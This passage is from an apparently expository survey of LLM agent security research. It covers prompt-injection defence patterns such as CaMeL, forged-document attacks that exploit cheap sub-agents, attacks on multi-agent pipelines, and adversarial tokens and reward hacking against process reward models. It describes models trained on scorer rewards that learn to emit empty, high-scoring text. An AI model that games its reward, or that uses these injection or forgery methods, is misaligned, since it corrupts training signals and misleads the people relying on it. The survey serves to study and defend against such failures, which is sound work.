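*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends six designs, including Willison's pattern and CaMeL. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. The designs achieve this by deliberately limiting the tasks an agent can do.

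The other four are simpler. An agent can choose from a fixed list of actions and never see their results. It can commit to a list of tool calls before reading anything. It can delete the user's words before writing its reply, so that a customer can't talk a sales assistant into a discount. Or it can give each document to a separate model that returns only a restricted answer, such as yes, no or a number, and combine the answers. This design, called *map-reduce*, is close to the iron-supplement pipeline.

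Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that these designs still allow some attacks. If a plan is to email today's schedule to the user's boss, text hidden in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. A map-reduce system that collects invoices can still mistake a malicious file for an invoice, though they point out that the attacker could have done the same by supplying a real one.

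The attack in the running example exploits this limit. The forged paper reports that a randomised trial found a benefit, and the reader extracts that claim in the required format. The tag correctly records that the finding came from the fourth paper, but the nine genuine findings carry the same kind of tag, so a policy that rejected findings from outside papers would reject all ten. Factored decomposition doesn't help either, because a fresh call would still pass on the false result.

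The same problem has come up in tests of several systems. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in their language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Randori's planner can declare in advance that an untrusted value is acceptable for a sensitive step, and it had done so here. Without that option, the system blocked the attack but also couldn't pay genuine bills described in files. An attack of this kind also succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's developers placed such attacks outside their threat model.

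Separation can still limit how much influence one false document has. Suppose ordinary code counts the findings, with $h$ papers reporting no benefit and $b$ reporting a benefit. An attacker who changes $m$ papers from "no benefit" to "benefit" can't reverse the majority as long as

$$h - b > 2m.$$

If all ten papers originally found no benefit, forging four of them doesn't change the majority result. A single model that reads all ten papers offers no such guarantee. However, a simple count treats a trial of 40 people like a trial of 4,000. If the code gives large trials more weight, the attacker can claim a very large trial in a forged paper.

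### Separate calls or access rules?

Hiding untrusted documents from the planner and giving the reader no tools are both access rules, so the effect of splitting the work into separate calls can't be fully separated from the effect of restricting access. But researchers can keep CaMeL's separate calls and switch off its policies on individual tool calls. Peters-Gill and colleagues did this throughout, and their average attack success rate still fell from 12.9% to 0.2%.

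Garby and colleagues examined what each part can guarantee by sorting the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests by whether a reasonable plan for the task would already contain the actions the attack needed. In 97 of them it would not, so writing the plan first is generally enough to stop the attack. If the user asks only for a summary of recent transactions, for example, the plan contains no payment for an attacker to redirect. In the other 47, the plan could already contain every action the attack needed, so stopping it required an additional defense.

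They also ran CaMeL with its policies off and on. The table combines both groups of attacks and counts only the runs that finished.

| Model and setting | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

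The policies stopped very few additional attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. These figures probably understate the policies' value, because with the policies off, nothing in CaMeL's design prevents the attacks in the group of 47. The models must have resisted most of those attacks on their own, and a better attack could succeed more often.

Two of the five successful attacks should have been impossible according to the sorting. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The attacker's text had no influence on the plan, but it could determine which tools the program used. Writing the plan first gives little protection if text in the document can still determine which actions the agent takes.

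Access rules can also work without a separate planner. Garby and colleagues describe TACIT, in which one model works in an ordinary loop and sees untrusted text. It acts by writing code, and a type checker (software that examines a program before it runs) rejects any code that would send protected data somewhere it shouldn't go. Attacks counted as successful in only one of 1,926 runs on AgentDojo, and that one counted because the agent quoted a hotel review containing the phrase used to detect success. These runs also used the benchmark's standard attacks, so the result doesn't show how TACIT would do against an adaptive attacker.

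Rules about the source of data do more than ordinary permissions, which only determine what tools an agent may use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can still leak secrets in a plausible message.

None of this depends on training a model on its steps. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model as planner and reader, and that model could equally be one trained only on outcomes. The evidence supports two choices about the software around a model, keeping contexts separate and controlling what each call can do, but it has very little bearing on process supervision.

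Separate calls do let a system enforce strict rules while blocking fewer actions and asking the user fewer questions. When a single model has read the ten papers, anything it writes afterwards might reflect the forged one. A system that tracks sources then has to treat both the answer and the colleague's email address as suspect, and either block the email or ask the user. In CaMeL, only the answer is tagged as coming from the papers. The address comes from the user's contacts, so the system can send the email without asking.

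## How a corrupted result passes from one component to the next

Access rules can prevent a forged paper from controlling a system's actions, but its false finding still enters as data that later steps must handle. In the iron-supplement pipeline, the call that combines the ten reports could use a far more capable model than the calls that wrote them, but that may not help much if the model isn't given the papers.

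### A forged record and a cheaper reader

Developers often save money by having an expensive model direct the work while a cheaper one does the reading. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested how this affects security. They used Claude Code and Codex, coding assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI in which one model, the *orchestrator*, can hand tasks to others, called sub-agents. Opus 5 directed the smaller Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-sol directed the cheaper GPT-5.6-terra in Codex. They also wrote a short program that worked the same way, so that they could control every part of it.

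The system had to answer questions about 180 invented facts, such as who designed a certain treaty, by searching a store of files. Each question had two possible answers, and no model could have learned the right one beforehand. The store always contained the genuine record, along with forged files that contradicted it. Every forgery had the same two visible flaws. It was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked the catalogue line that all genuine records had. The attack succeeded if the system gave the attacker's answer to a question it got right without the forgery.

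One forgery was a correction notice, another was a note in which a senior archivist claimed the record had been misread, and a third repeated the false claim in several files. The "combined" forgery used all three. The table shows the number of successful attacks. A dash means Wang and Mannby did not run that test.

| Program and forgery | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong delegating to weak | Strong delegating to its equal |
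|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, combined | 1/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code, correction | 31/180 | – | 128/180 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
| Codex, combined | 99/180 | – | 122/180 | – |
| Codex, correction | 172/180 | – | 180/180 | – |
| Codex, repetition | 0/180 | – | 0/180 | – |
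| Own program, combined | 27/180 | – | 149/180 | – |
| Own program, repetition | 0/540 | – | 553/900 | 11/540 |

The first row shows the clearest difference. With the combined forgery, Opus 5 almost never gave the false answer when it read the files itself, but it did so 42% of the time when Haiku read them.

These figures don't fully support the paper's title. The system was much safer than its weakest member against the combined forgery, where that member failed 76% of the time alone, but their failure rates were close with the archivist's note. Delegation did the most damage where the orchestrator would usually have caught the forgery by itself. In Codex, the strong model accepted the correction notice 172 times out of 180 without delegation, so delegation could add few failures. Wang and Mannby report only two failures in 1,080 trials in which strong models read the files directly, but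 that count leaves out the forgeries that often fooled them. Across the whole table, strong models reading alone failed 331 times in 1,980, or 17%.

The most effective forgery differed between programs. Repetition succeeded 61% of the time in Wang and Mannby's own program but never in Codex. Instructions openly addressed to automated readers failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. A model that has learned to ignore commands in documents may have no defence against a document that only makes a false claim.

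### Is the reader to blame?

Delegating a task changes several things at once, so Wang and Mannby ran controls. When the store contained no forgery, delegation never produced the false answer in either product, which rules out ordinary loss of information as the cause. When the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator, the attack nearly always failed. In their own program, Opus 4.6 gave the false answer on 148 of 180 facts when it delegated to the small open model gpt-oss-20b, 98 when it delegated to GPT-4o-mini, and 4 when it delegated to another copy of itself.

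Another possible cause is the wording of the task. An orchestrator that reads the files itself has to choose between two named answers, but it typically asks a sub-agent only to summarise what the files say. Wang and Mannby repeated the test, passing the original question to the sub-agent word for word, but they could do this only in their own program and give no figure for the result. The wording may therefore still contribute to the failures in Claude Code and Codex.

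How a false claim arrives also affects whether a model adopts it. Models adopted the same false report 85% of the time (102 of 120) when it came as a sub-agent's result and 46% of the time (18 of 39) when it came as a message from another agent. In simulations with 18 models, those that best resisted another agent's unsupported assertion tended to be fooled most often by a forged document.

The effect also appeared outside the original store of records. In an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, the combined forgery succeeded in none of 59 trials when the strong model read alone and in 32 of 60 when the model delegated. The forgery did not work in a code repository, where a model can check a claim with a single search.

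Testing Haiku, the cheap reader, alone would not have shown which facts were at risk. Of the 75 failures in the first row of the table, 57 were on facts that Haiku had also got wrong alone, the number expected by chance, and 18 were on facts it had got right. Some of this mismatch is noise, since repeated runs on the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

### What a summary leaves out

Claude Code keeps the messages its sub-agents send, so Wang and Mannby could read what they had told Opus 5. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgery itself, it pointed out in all 180 runs that the forgery lacked *provenance*, the information about where a record comes from. Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96.

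| What Opus 5 had to go on | Runs | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| The files themselves | 180 | 1 (0.6%) |
| A report that mentioned the missing provenance | 96 | 21 (22%) |
| A report that did not mention it | 84 | 54 (64%) |

Losing the warning seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 still gave false answers far more often when it read a report containing the warning than when it read the files. Wang and Mannby also didn't control which reports kept the warning, so Haiku may have left it out in cases that were harder for other reasons. With the archivist's note, reports without the warning led to a false answer 13% of the time and reports with it 7% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

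Wang and Mannby also suggest that delegation removes the orchestrator's occasion to check. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 turns using tools when it searched for itself and 3.2 when it delegated. An orchestrator that searches is likely to come across the genuine record and notice that the dates don't fit. This would also explain why the attack failed in the code repository, where checking is easy. But delegation changes what the orchestrator reads as well as how often it checks, and the experiment can't separate the two. A direct test, which they have not run, would keep the delegation and either require or forbid the orchestrator to look once at the genuine record.

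Accidents can remove information in a similar way. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately disrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. The system always gave some immediate sign of trouble when the message carrying evidence to the last steps disappeared completely, but when that message arrived with required parts missing, 76% of the resulting failures gave no such sign. In one case, three required pieces of evidence were missing, but the message was still readable and the verifying agent accepted it. A report without the catalogue line is just as hard to recognise as incomplete.

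A check at the end of a pipeline may come too late. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tracked invented facts through a sequence of agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's text. A check at the end reduced the share of false claims that survived only from 60.7% to 58.4%. In one example, a company's cost of sales was given as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. If later agents use that number to calculate a profit margin and then describe the company as struggling, the final text no longer contains a cost figure to check. By the last handoff, nearly 90% of the errors were ones that no later check could catch. These errors arose without an attacker, and an attacker's false claims might survive more or less often.

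### Letting a later step see the source

Wang and Mannby also simulated a longer chain, in which an attacker misled one model (the worker) and the worker reported its conclusion to another (the aggregator), which gave the final answer. They tried five aggregators, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5. None gave a wrong answer in 780 trials with an honest worker. When the attack had fooled the worker, all five almost always repeated its error (751 of 757 cases overall).

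Giving the same aggregator models the original source reduced their errors to zero, although the workers were as misled as before. This strongly suggests that the aggregators had failed because they lacked evidence.

Wang and Mannby then tested defences in Claude Code or a similar working system, with 40 trials each. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 15 of 40 trials. It succeeded 3 times with a verifier that made the sub-agent quote the original record, and once with a verifier that only warned that the store might be unreliable. This difference is too small to show which verifier is better. A general warning is easy to add, but it could also make a model doubt genuine records, which these trials did not measure. When the orchestrator read the record itself, the attack never succeeded, but this gave up some of the savings from delegation.

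In these experiments, the source was genuine, unlike the fourth paper in the iron-supplement example. Access to a forged source helps only if the forgery has flaws that the reader missed or if other evidence contradicts it.

### Four attacks on a ten-agent pipeline

Wang and Mannby's results suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal for the step that reads outside material, but Bappy and colleagues concluded from attacks on their ten-agent pipeline that the choice hardly matters. They ran four kinds of attack with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, using the same model for every agent in each run. They chose the four attacks by looking for matching failures in 147 recorded runs without attacks.

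| Attack | What the attacker does | Success rate across the three models | Recorded runs with a similar failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in retrieved material | 61–72% | 102 of 147 |
| Consensus poisoning | Supplies a false result or a fake approval from a reviewer | 79–83% | 78 of 147 |
| Plan hijacking | Makes the system believe its task is finished | 81–86% | 56 of 147 |
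| Agent substitution | Answers in place of a legitimate agent | 76–78% | 77 of 147 |

The pipeline rarely recovered, even though three of its agents had the job of finding mistakes. Its best recovery rate was 22%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under agent substitution, and under prompt injection every model recovered less than 10% of the time. Injected content typically passed through four to six handoffs, so the reviewing agents had several opportunities to stop it.

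Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Bappy and colleagues call prompt injection the most effective attack, but it has the lowest success rate of the four. They may have meant that it does the most damage, since it caused the largest fall in accuracy. The success rates are also hard to compare because each attack had its own definition of success. An injection had to pass through at least two handoffs unflagged, whereas a hijacking succeeded if the system carried out less than half of its plan. The number of runs is unclear because four attacks with three variants each on three models make 36 runs per task. The reported total of 1,080 runs therefore implies 30 tasks, but they report 20.

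Bappy and colleagues report a largest difference of 7 percentage points between models and a difference of 25 between attacks. They take this roughly fourfold ratio as evidence for their main conclusion, that the architecture is responsible. But their own results for prompt injection range from 61% to 72%, an 11-point difference that reduces the ratio to about two. Even a large difference between attacks would show only that some attacks work better than others.

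They also offer a formal argument. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the pipeline, $\mathcal{M}$ the model that runs it, and $\mathcal{B}_k(m, e)$ equal 1 if message $m$ on connection $e$ passes the check that would stop attack $k$. They write the probability of success as

$$\mathcal{S}(\mathcal{G}, \mathcal{M}, k) = \Pr_{(m,e) \sim \mathcal{G}}\big[\mathcal{B}_k(m, e) = 0\big],$$

and point out that $\mathcal{M}$ does not appear on the right. But the messages come from the model, so a model that ignores an injected instruction sends different messages from one that obeys it. The equation leaves the model out by assumption.

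Wang and Mannby's experiment is a better test of this claim because they kept the arrangement the same and changed the reader. In Claude Code, 75 attacks succeeded with one reader and none with another. But the five models they tested as aggregators passed on the same errors at nearly the same rate, much as Bappy and colleagues would expect. Perhaps both teams are right about different parts of a pipeline, and a strong model helps where outside text comes in but much less at later steps that receive only reports.

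Bappy and colleagues had no single model for comparison. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) does include single agents. It reports that two existing attacks succeeded against them 37% to 77% of the time but never against three multi-agent systems, though the single agents and multi-agent systems ran on different platforms. The difference may be due more to the attacks than to the systems. According to *From Spark to Fire* (2026), plainly worded false claims almost never spread in most of the multi-agent systems tested, but claims worded to suit an agent's role spread much more.

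### How the agents are arranged

An early comparison of arrangements used models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in each of six systems faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting mistakes into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat ones, where agents talk back and forth as equals. It fell by only 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where an agent at the top compares several versions of the work. (The paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems instead, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.)

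The comparison between linear and hierarchical systems was not quite even, because the faulty agent was the only programmer in the linear systems but one of two debaters in front of a judge in one of the hierarchical systems. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) adds that tests of linear systems often include no later step that could correct a mistake, so a poor result may be due more to that omission than to the linear order.

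Syntax errors did less harm than code that ran but did the wrong thing, and a comment claiming that a bug had been fixed could persuade the other agents to accept faulty code. Occasionally, an inserted error was so obvious that another agent asked for a correction, and the revision improved the result by also removing a mistake that was already there, but an attacker would avoid such obvious errors.

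Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, who studied disrupted messages, use these names differently, so their results seem to contradict this ranking. Their hierarchical system, a supervisor with a single worker, completed 3.2% of tasks under faults, and their sequential system completed 3.3%. Their flat system, a chain with an extra connection that carries the worker's original evidence straight to the final decision, completed 53.0%. In both studies, the best arrangement gave the deciding agent more than one source.

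Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that the extra connection helped only when the fault occurred at the handoff it bypassed. The connection raised the success rate by about 66 points when the message with the evidence was lost there, but made almost no difference when the fault occurred earlier. If the worker has already accepted a forged paper, both connections carry the same false finding. The other two systems also scored low partly because the scoring could count a correct answer as a failure if the expected evidence had not arrived.

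More agents and more connections can help if agents fail at random. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, had groups of agents discuss a problem for three rounds and then vote, while each agent had a probability $p$ of giving a random answer in any round. They measured resilience as

$$R = \frac{1}{F(0)} \int_0^1 F(p)\, dp,$$

where $F(p)$ is the group's accuracy at failure rate $p$. A group that lost no accuracy would score 1. In a test on chess moves, groups stayed well ahead of a single agent as failures increased, and resilience generally rose with the number of agents and connections. The arrangements that their method produced tended to give every agent the same number of connections instead of routing everything through a central one. With ten agents on mathematics problems, it reached about 0.81 whether it could use 10 connections or 30, so good placement may matter more than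 number.

Random failures like these are a best case for voting, unlike the correlated errors that a forged document can cause.

Connections can also spread a false claim. *From Spark to Fire* models this in a similar way to an epidemic. If $\beta$ is the rate at which a false claim passes along a connection, $\delta$ the rate at which agents correct it, and $\rho(A)$ the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes who is connected to whom, then the claim initially grows when

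$$\beta\, \rho(A) > \delta.$$

For five agents in a ring, each connected to two neighbours, $\rho(A)$ is 2. If all five are connected to one another, it is 4, so correction has to be twice as fast to stop the claim from spreading. An additional connection therefore makes a system safer only if it is more likely to carry a correction than an error. Claims that started with a well-connected agent did more harm, which is a disadvantage of relying on one coordinator. Huang and colleagues likewise found that a faulty agent did more damage when it assigned tasks than when it carried them out.

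### Correction has to come early and remove the error

Huang and colleagues also tested a remedy. They told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and added an inspector to read and correct all messages. In a three-agent chain that writes code, a faulty programmer agent had reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%. With both measures, accuracy rose to 75.0%.

This remedy did much worse in a later test. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, put deliberately misleading text into the agents' instructions, the task or the agents' outputs on two software benchmarks. The system with challengers and an inspector scored 68% and 45% without the misleading text, but only between 4% and 15% with it. MA-Mesh, in which agents check one another's work against each role's requirements and the system replaces an agent that keeps failing, scored between 44% and 64% under attack. Lee and colleagues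 were testing their own system against a rival, and they assume that an attacker can't tamper with the parts that do the checking and replacing. They also didn't test a single-agent system under these attacks.

Replacing faulty agents seems to be an important part of the design. When Lee and colleagues combined several kinds of accidental fault on one of the benchmarks, MA-Mesh scored 49.8%. It scored 4.1% when agents could still criticise one another but the system no longer replaced any of them. Some of these faults shut an agent down completely, which criticism cannot fix. *From Spark to Fire* reports a similar result for false claims. Detecting them did not reliably stop their spread unless the system also isolated them or returned to an earlier state, and corrections became less effective as more of the agents' shared context came to depend on the false claim.

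A step that can redo earlier work may stop an error without detecting it. *OrchestraBench* (2026) introduced one error at the start of pipelines with three to seven stages, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on arithmetic. Three kinds of error, including contradictory outputs and irrelevant material in the context, spread as far as possible at every pipeline length. Errors from a failed tool never spread, because the next agent did the calculation without the tool. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in website administration tasks. Of 110 runs that lost an observation, 82 later obtained the table they needed, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 that never obtained it failed.

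A model call can easily recalculate a sum, but it can't rerun a medical trial. In the iron-supplement pipeline, what it takes to contain an error depends on where it starts.

| Where the falsehood starts | What lets the pipeline contain it | What makes the pipeline pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| In a report, after a correct reading of the paper | The combining call can open the paper, or receives the evidence by a second route | The report is the only thing it receives |
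| In a forged paper with visible flaws | A strong reader, or a report that keeps details such as dates and registration numbers for a later check | A cheap reader that returns only the finding |
| In a forged paper without visible flaws | Evidence from elsewhere, such as a trial registry | Every check that relies on the paper itself |

The last row is the hardest case for any design. Wang and Mannby tested a correction notice with both flaws removed. In Claude Code, the strong model accepted the notice on 175 of 180 facts when it read the file alone and on 173 when it delegated the reading. In Codex, it accepted the notice on all 180 facts under both conditions. When nothing in the file revealed the forgery, it made little difference which model read the file or how many steps followed.

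## Attacks on models that score reasoning steps

A process reward model could catch a false step before later steps build on it. But FAR.AI expected this kind of helper model to be vulnerable, both to outside attackers and to the model trained on its scores.

### How a scorer learns, and how step scores become one score

The best-known process reward model comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). People labelled steps in solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, normally stopping at the first negative step, and produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned a language model to predict the label after each step. The resulting model reads a solution once and gives each step a probability of being correct.

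Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate labels instead. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a model finishes a partial solution many times and the label is the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets a label of 0.75. A scorer trained on these labels estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so it should rate a true but useless remark highly only if that chance is high, whereas a scorer trained on human labels may do so simply because the remark is correct.

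To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ into one number. Three common rules are

$$R_{\text{last}} = r_n, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{prod}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i.$$

The rules can rank the same solutions differently, as these made-up scores show.

| Solution | Step scores | Last step | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
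| One bad step | 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| The same, with filler added at the end | 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.92, 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Four fairly good steps | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A single empty remark | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last-step rule ranks the solution with the bad step above the one with four fairly good steps, while the other two rules do the reverse. Filler at the end raises the last-step score, but no text that an attacker appends can raise the minimum or the product, as long as each step's score depends only on the text up to that step. Adding a score can't raise the minimum, and multiplying the product by a number no greater than 1 can't increase it. None of the rules corrects a scorer that gives a high score to a remark with no content.

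The choice of rule for combining step scores hardly matters on ordinary solutions. In one comparison by Lightman and colleagues, choosing solutions by the product of their step scores led to a correct answer on 78.2% of problems, and choosing by the minimum did so on 77.6%.

### What the first experiments measured

Uesato and colleagues had a model with 70 billion parameters write 96 solutions to each grade-school problem. A majority vote among the solutions gave the right answer 77.7% of the time. Weighting the votes by a reward model's scores raised this to 85.2% with an outcome reward model and 85.9% with a process reward model. A faulty step was found in 4.4% of the correct answers chosen with the outcome model and 3.5% of those chosen with the process model, a difference well within the disagreement between raters. The outcome model may have done so well because it had in effect learned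 to judge steps. Its predictions agreed better with the human labels for steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on.

Lightman and colleagues found that a process reward model clearly outperformed an outcome reward model on harder problems. Their generator, based on GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and the solution that the process model scored highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent examinations, which the models could not have seen in training, the process model reached 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. Because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical training sets, and step supervision still performed better.

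Neither team tested inputs written to fool the scorer, but one result from Lightman and colleagues comes close to such a test. Picking the highest-scoring solution from a pool is a kind of search, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that scores highly. On the easiest fifth of the problems, accuracy with the outcome model fell slightly as the pool grew, while accuracy with the process model did not.

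That is weak evidence about attacks, because the generator's outputs were attempts to solve the problems, not to fool the scorer. The process model also had an advantage in its training data. During most of the labelling, people saw mainly wrong solutions that the current scorer had rated highly, and the researchers retrained the scorer on the new labels after each round. The outcome model was trained on an ordinary sample. The process model's resistance may therefore have come more from training on its own mistakes than from having labels on steps. It still accepted some wrong solutions, including a probability calculation that counted only half of the favourable outcomes.

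### Editing a solution

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested open process reward models much harder in *Reward Under Attack*. They used two Skywork scorers, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter scorer from the Qwen family. The Skywork models estimate the chance of eventual success, so they used the score for the last step. The Qwen model is meant to detect the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

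They first measured how the scores changed when GPT-4o edited the solutions. Some edits changed only the style, and others broke the connection between the solution and the problem or added an unfounded assumption. The team checked the edits automatically and reviewed those with the largest effects by hand. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two larger scorers.

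| Edit | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

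A good scorer should give the same score after the first four edits, and both models did. The other edits should change the score substantially, but they did not always do so. Qwen usually detected when the numbers no longer matched, but its score hardly changed when the question was removed. Skywork's score changed only slightly in response to invented assumptions.

The results for swapped questions are unclear. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalised them and Qwen mostly did not, but their averages show a larger fall in score for Qwen. Some small changes in score may also be reasonable. For instance, their example of an unfounded assumption, that two numbers are both greater than 20, need not make the rest of the calculation wrong. The original solutions came from a benchmark for locating errors, so some presumably contained errors already, and their scores may have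 had little room to fall.

The edits suggest that each scorer checks some things and misses others, so an attacker could look for what it misses. Tiwari and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the scorers detect fluent writing more than they check reasoning, but a scorer that responded only to fluency would not have lowered its score so much when the numbers in the question changed.

### Searching for tokens that raise the score

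Next, the team looked for text that would raise the score of a flawed solution. With white-box access, they used gradients to find up to 100 tokens that maximized the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions from the following year's competition.

| Scorer | Search problems, no tokens → 100 tokens | New problems, no tokens → 100 tokens |
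|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.24 → 0.95 | 0.31 → 0.92 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.38 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.66 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.25 |

The attack worked extremely well on the smallest scorer. The tokens were mostly formatting symbols and mathematical connectives such as "Therefore", so they fixed nothing in the solutions. They still worked almost as well on problems that the search had not used. The score also stayed high under a fairly wide range of small changes to the tokens, so the attack did not depend on one exact sequence.

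The larger Skywork scorer's score barely changed, and Qwen's fell. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that size protected the Skywork scorer and that taking the minimum step score protected Qwen, because raising one step's score tends to lower another's. Taking the minimum does rule out the attack used on Skywork, which placed the tokens after the solution, so they placed Qwen's tokens between the question and the solution, where they could influence every later step.

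But this experiment can't show that taking the minimum step score stopped the attack on Qwen. Qwen also differs from Skywork in its training, in what its scores mean, and in where the tokens were placed. Skywork-7B was nearly as resistant without using the minimum. A cleaner test would combine one scorer's step scores by each rule in turn and run a new search against each version.

The search may also have been too weak. It was meant to raise Qwen's score but lowered it by 0.22. Taking the minimum of the step scores makes a gradient search harder, because the gradient passes only through whichever step currently scores lowest. This may have hidden a weakness without removing it, as with the image classifiers whose defences blocked gradients. A search that used only the scores, without gradients, might do better.

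Eight solutions is also a very small sample. Before any attack, Qwen gave an average score of 0.66 to the flawed solutions from one year and 0.29 to those from the next. Such a large gap between two sets of eight makes small changes hard to interpret, though it can't explain a rise from 0.24 to 0.95. The 0.66 average also shows that Qwen often misjudged flawed solutions even without an attack.

In practice, few outsiders can write directly into the text a scorer reads. In the iron-supplement example, the attacker would have to put the tokens in the forged paper, and they would reach the scorer only if the system passed it the paper or copied the tokens into its reasoning. An attacker who controls the question has a more direct route, because text at the end of a question is in the same position where the team placed Qwen's tokens.

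### Training a model against the scorer

A model in training needs no special access to the scorer's input, because the scorer reads everything the model writes. In their last experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME problems and rewarded it only with a process reward model's score. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely, whether or not they were correct.

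With Skywork-1.5B as the scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 as the model learned to write elaborate solutions, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

To find out how much of the gain came from style, the team had the trained model solve new problems and then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained model, 0.641 for the trained one, and 0.472 for the trained model's solutions after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared was

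$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

The other 57% remained after rewording, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. It could come from other features that raise the score, such as the number of steps or the kinds of method the solution mentions. In the editing test, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork scorer's ratings by only 0.02 on average, so the loss here was much greater than rewording alone would normally cause.

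Qwen-7B, which had resisted the token search, failed faster. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Like the empty remark in the made-up example, this sentence contains no error, so a scorer that looks for errors has nothing to penalise. Taking the minimum may have made this worse, since an extra step can lower the score but never raise it, though the product would have had the same effect.

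The two tests therefore rank the scorers in opposite orders, depending on what the attacker can change. The token search had to keep the flawed solution, and its worst step still lowered its score, whereas the model in training could leave out every step that might be wrong.

The result depends partly on how weak the trained model was. AIME problems are very hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so it had almost no correct solutions to learn from, and fooling the scorer was by far the easier way to earn reward. The team didn't train a stronger model or use the 7-billion-parameter Skywork scorer in this test. They also didn't train a model with rewards for correct final answers. That model might have learned very little, because it would almost never have received a reward, but it could not have earned a high reward at zero accuracy.

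Uesato and colleagues had trained against a process reward model without such a collapse. Their method generated 96 candidates at each step and kept the highest-scoring one, and the model then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. Final-answer accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.1%, while the share of correct answers with faulty steps stayed about the same. Their model was far larger, the problems were easy enough for it to solve most of them, and they stopped training when final-answer accuracy peaked. Training on step scores can evidently work when the model is able to find correct solutions and someone also checks the final answers.

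Tiwari and colleagues recommend checking the final answer as well as scoring the steps, testing scorers by training against them before use, and combining scorers that have different weaknesses. They did not test these combinations. A final-answer check would have exposed both failures, since nearly every answer was wrong or missing.

### Scorers that judge the whole response

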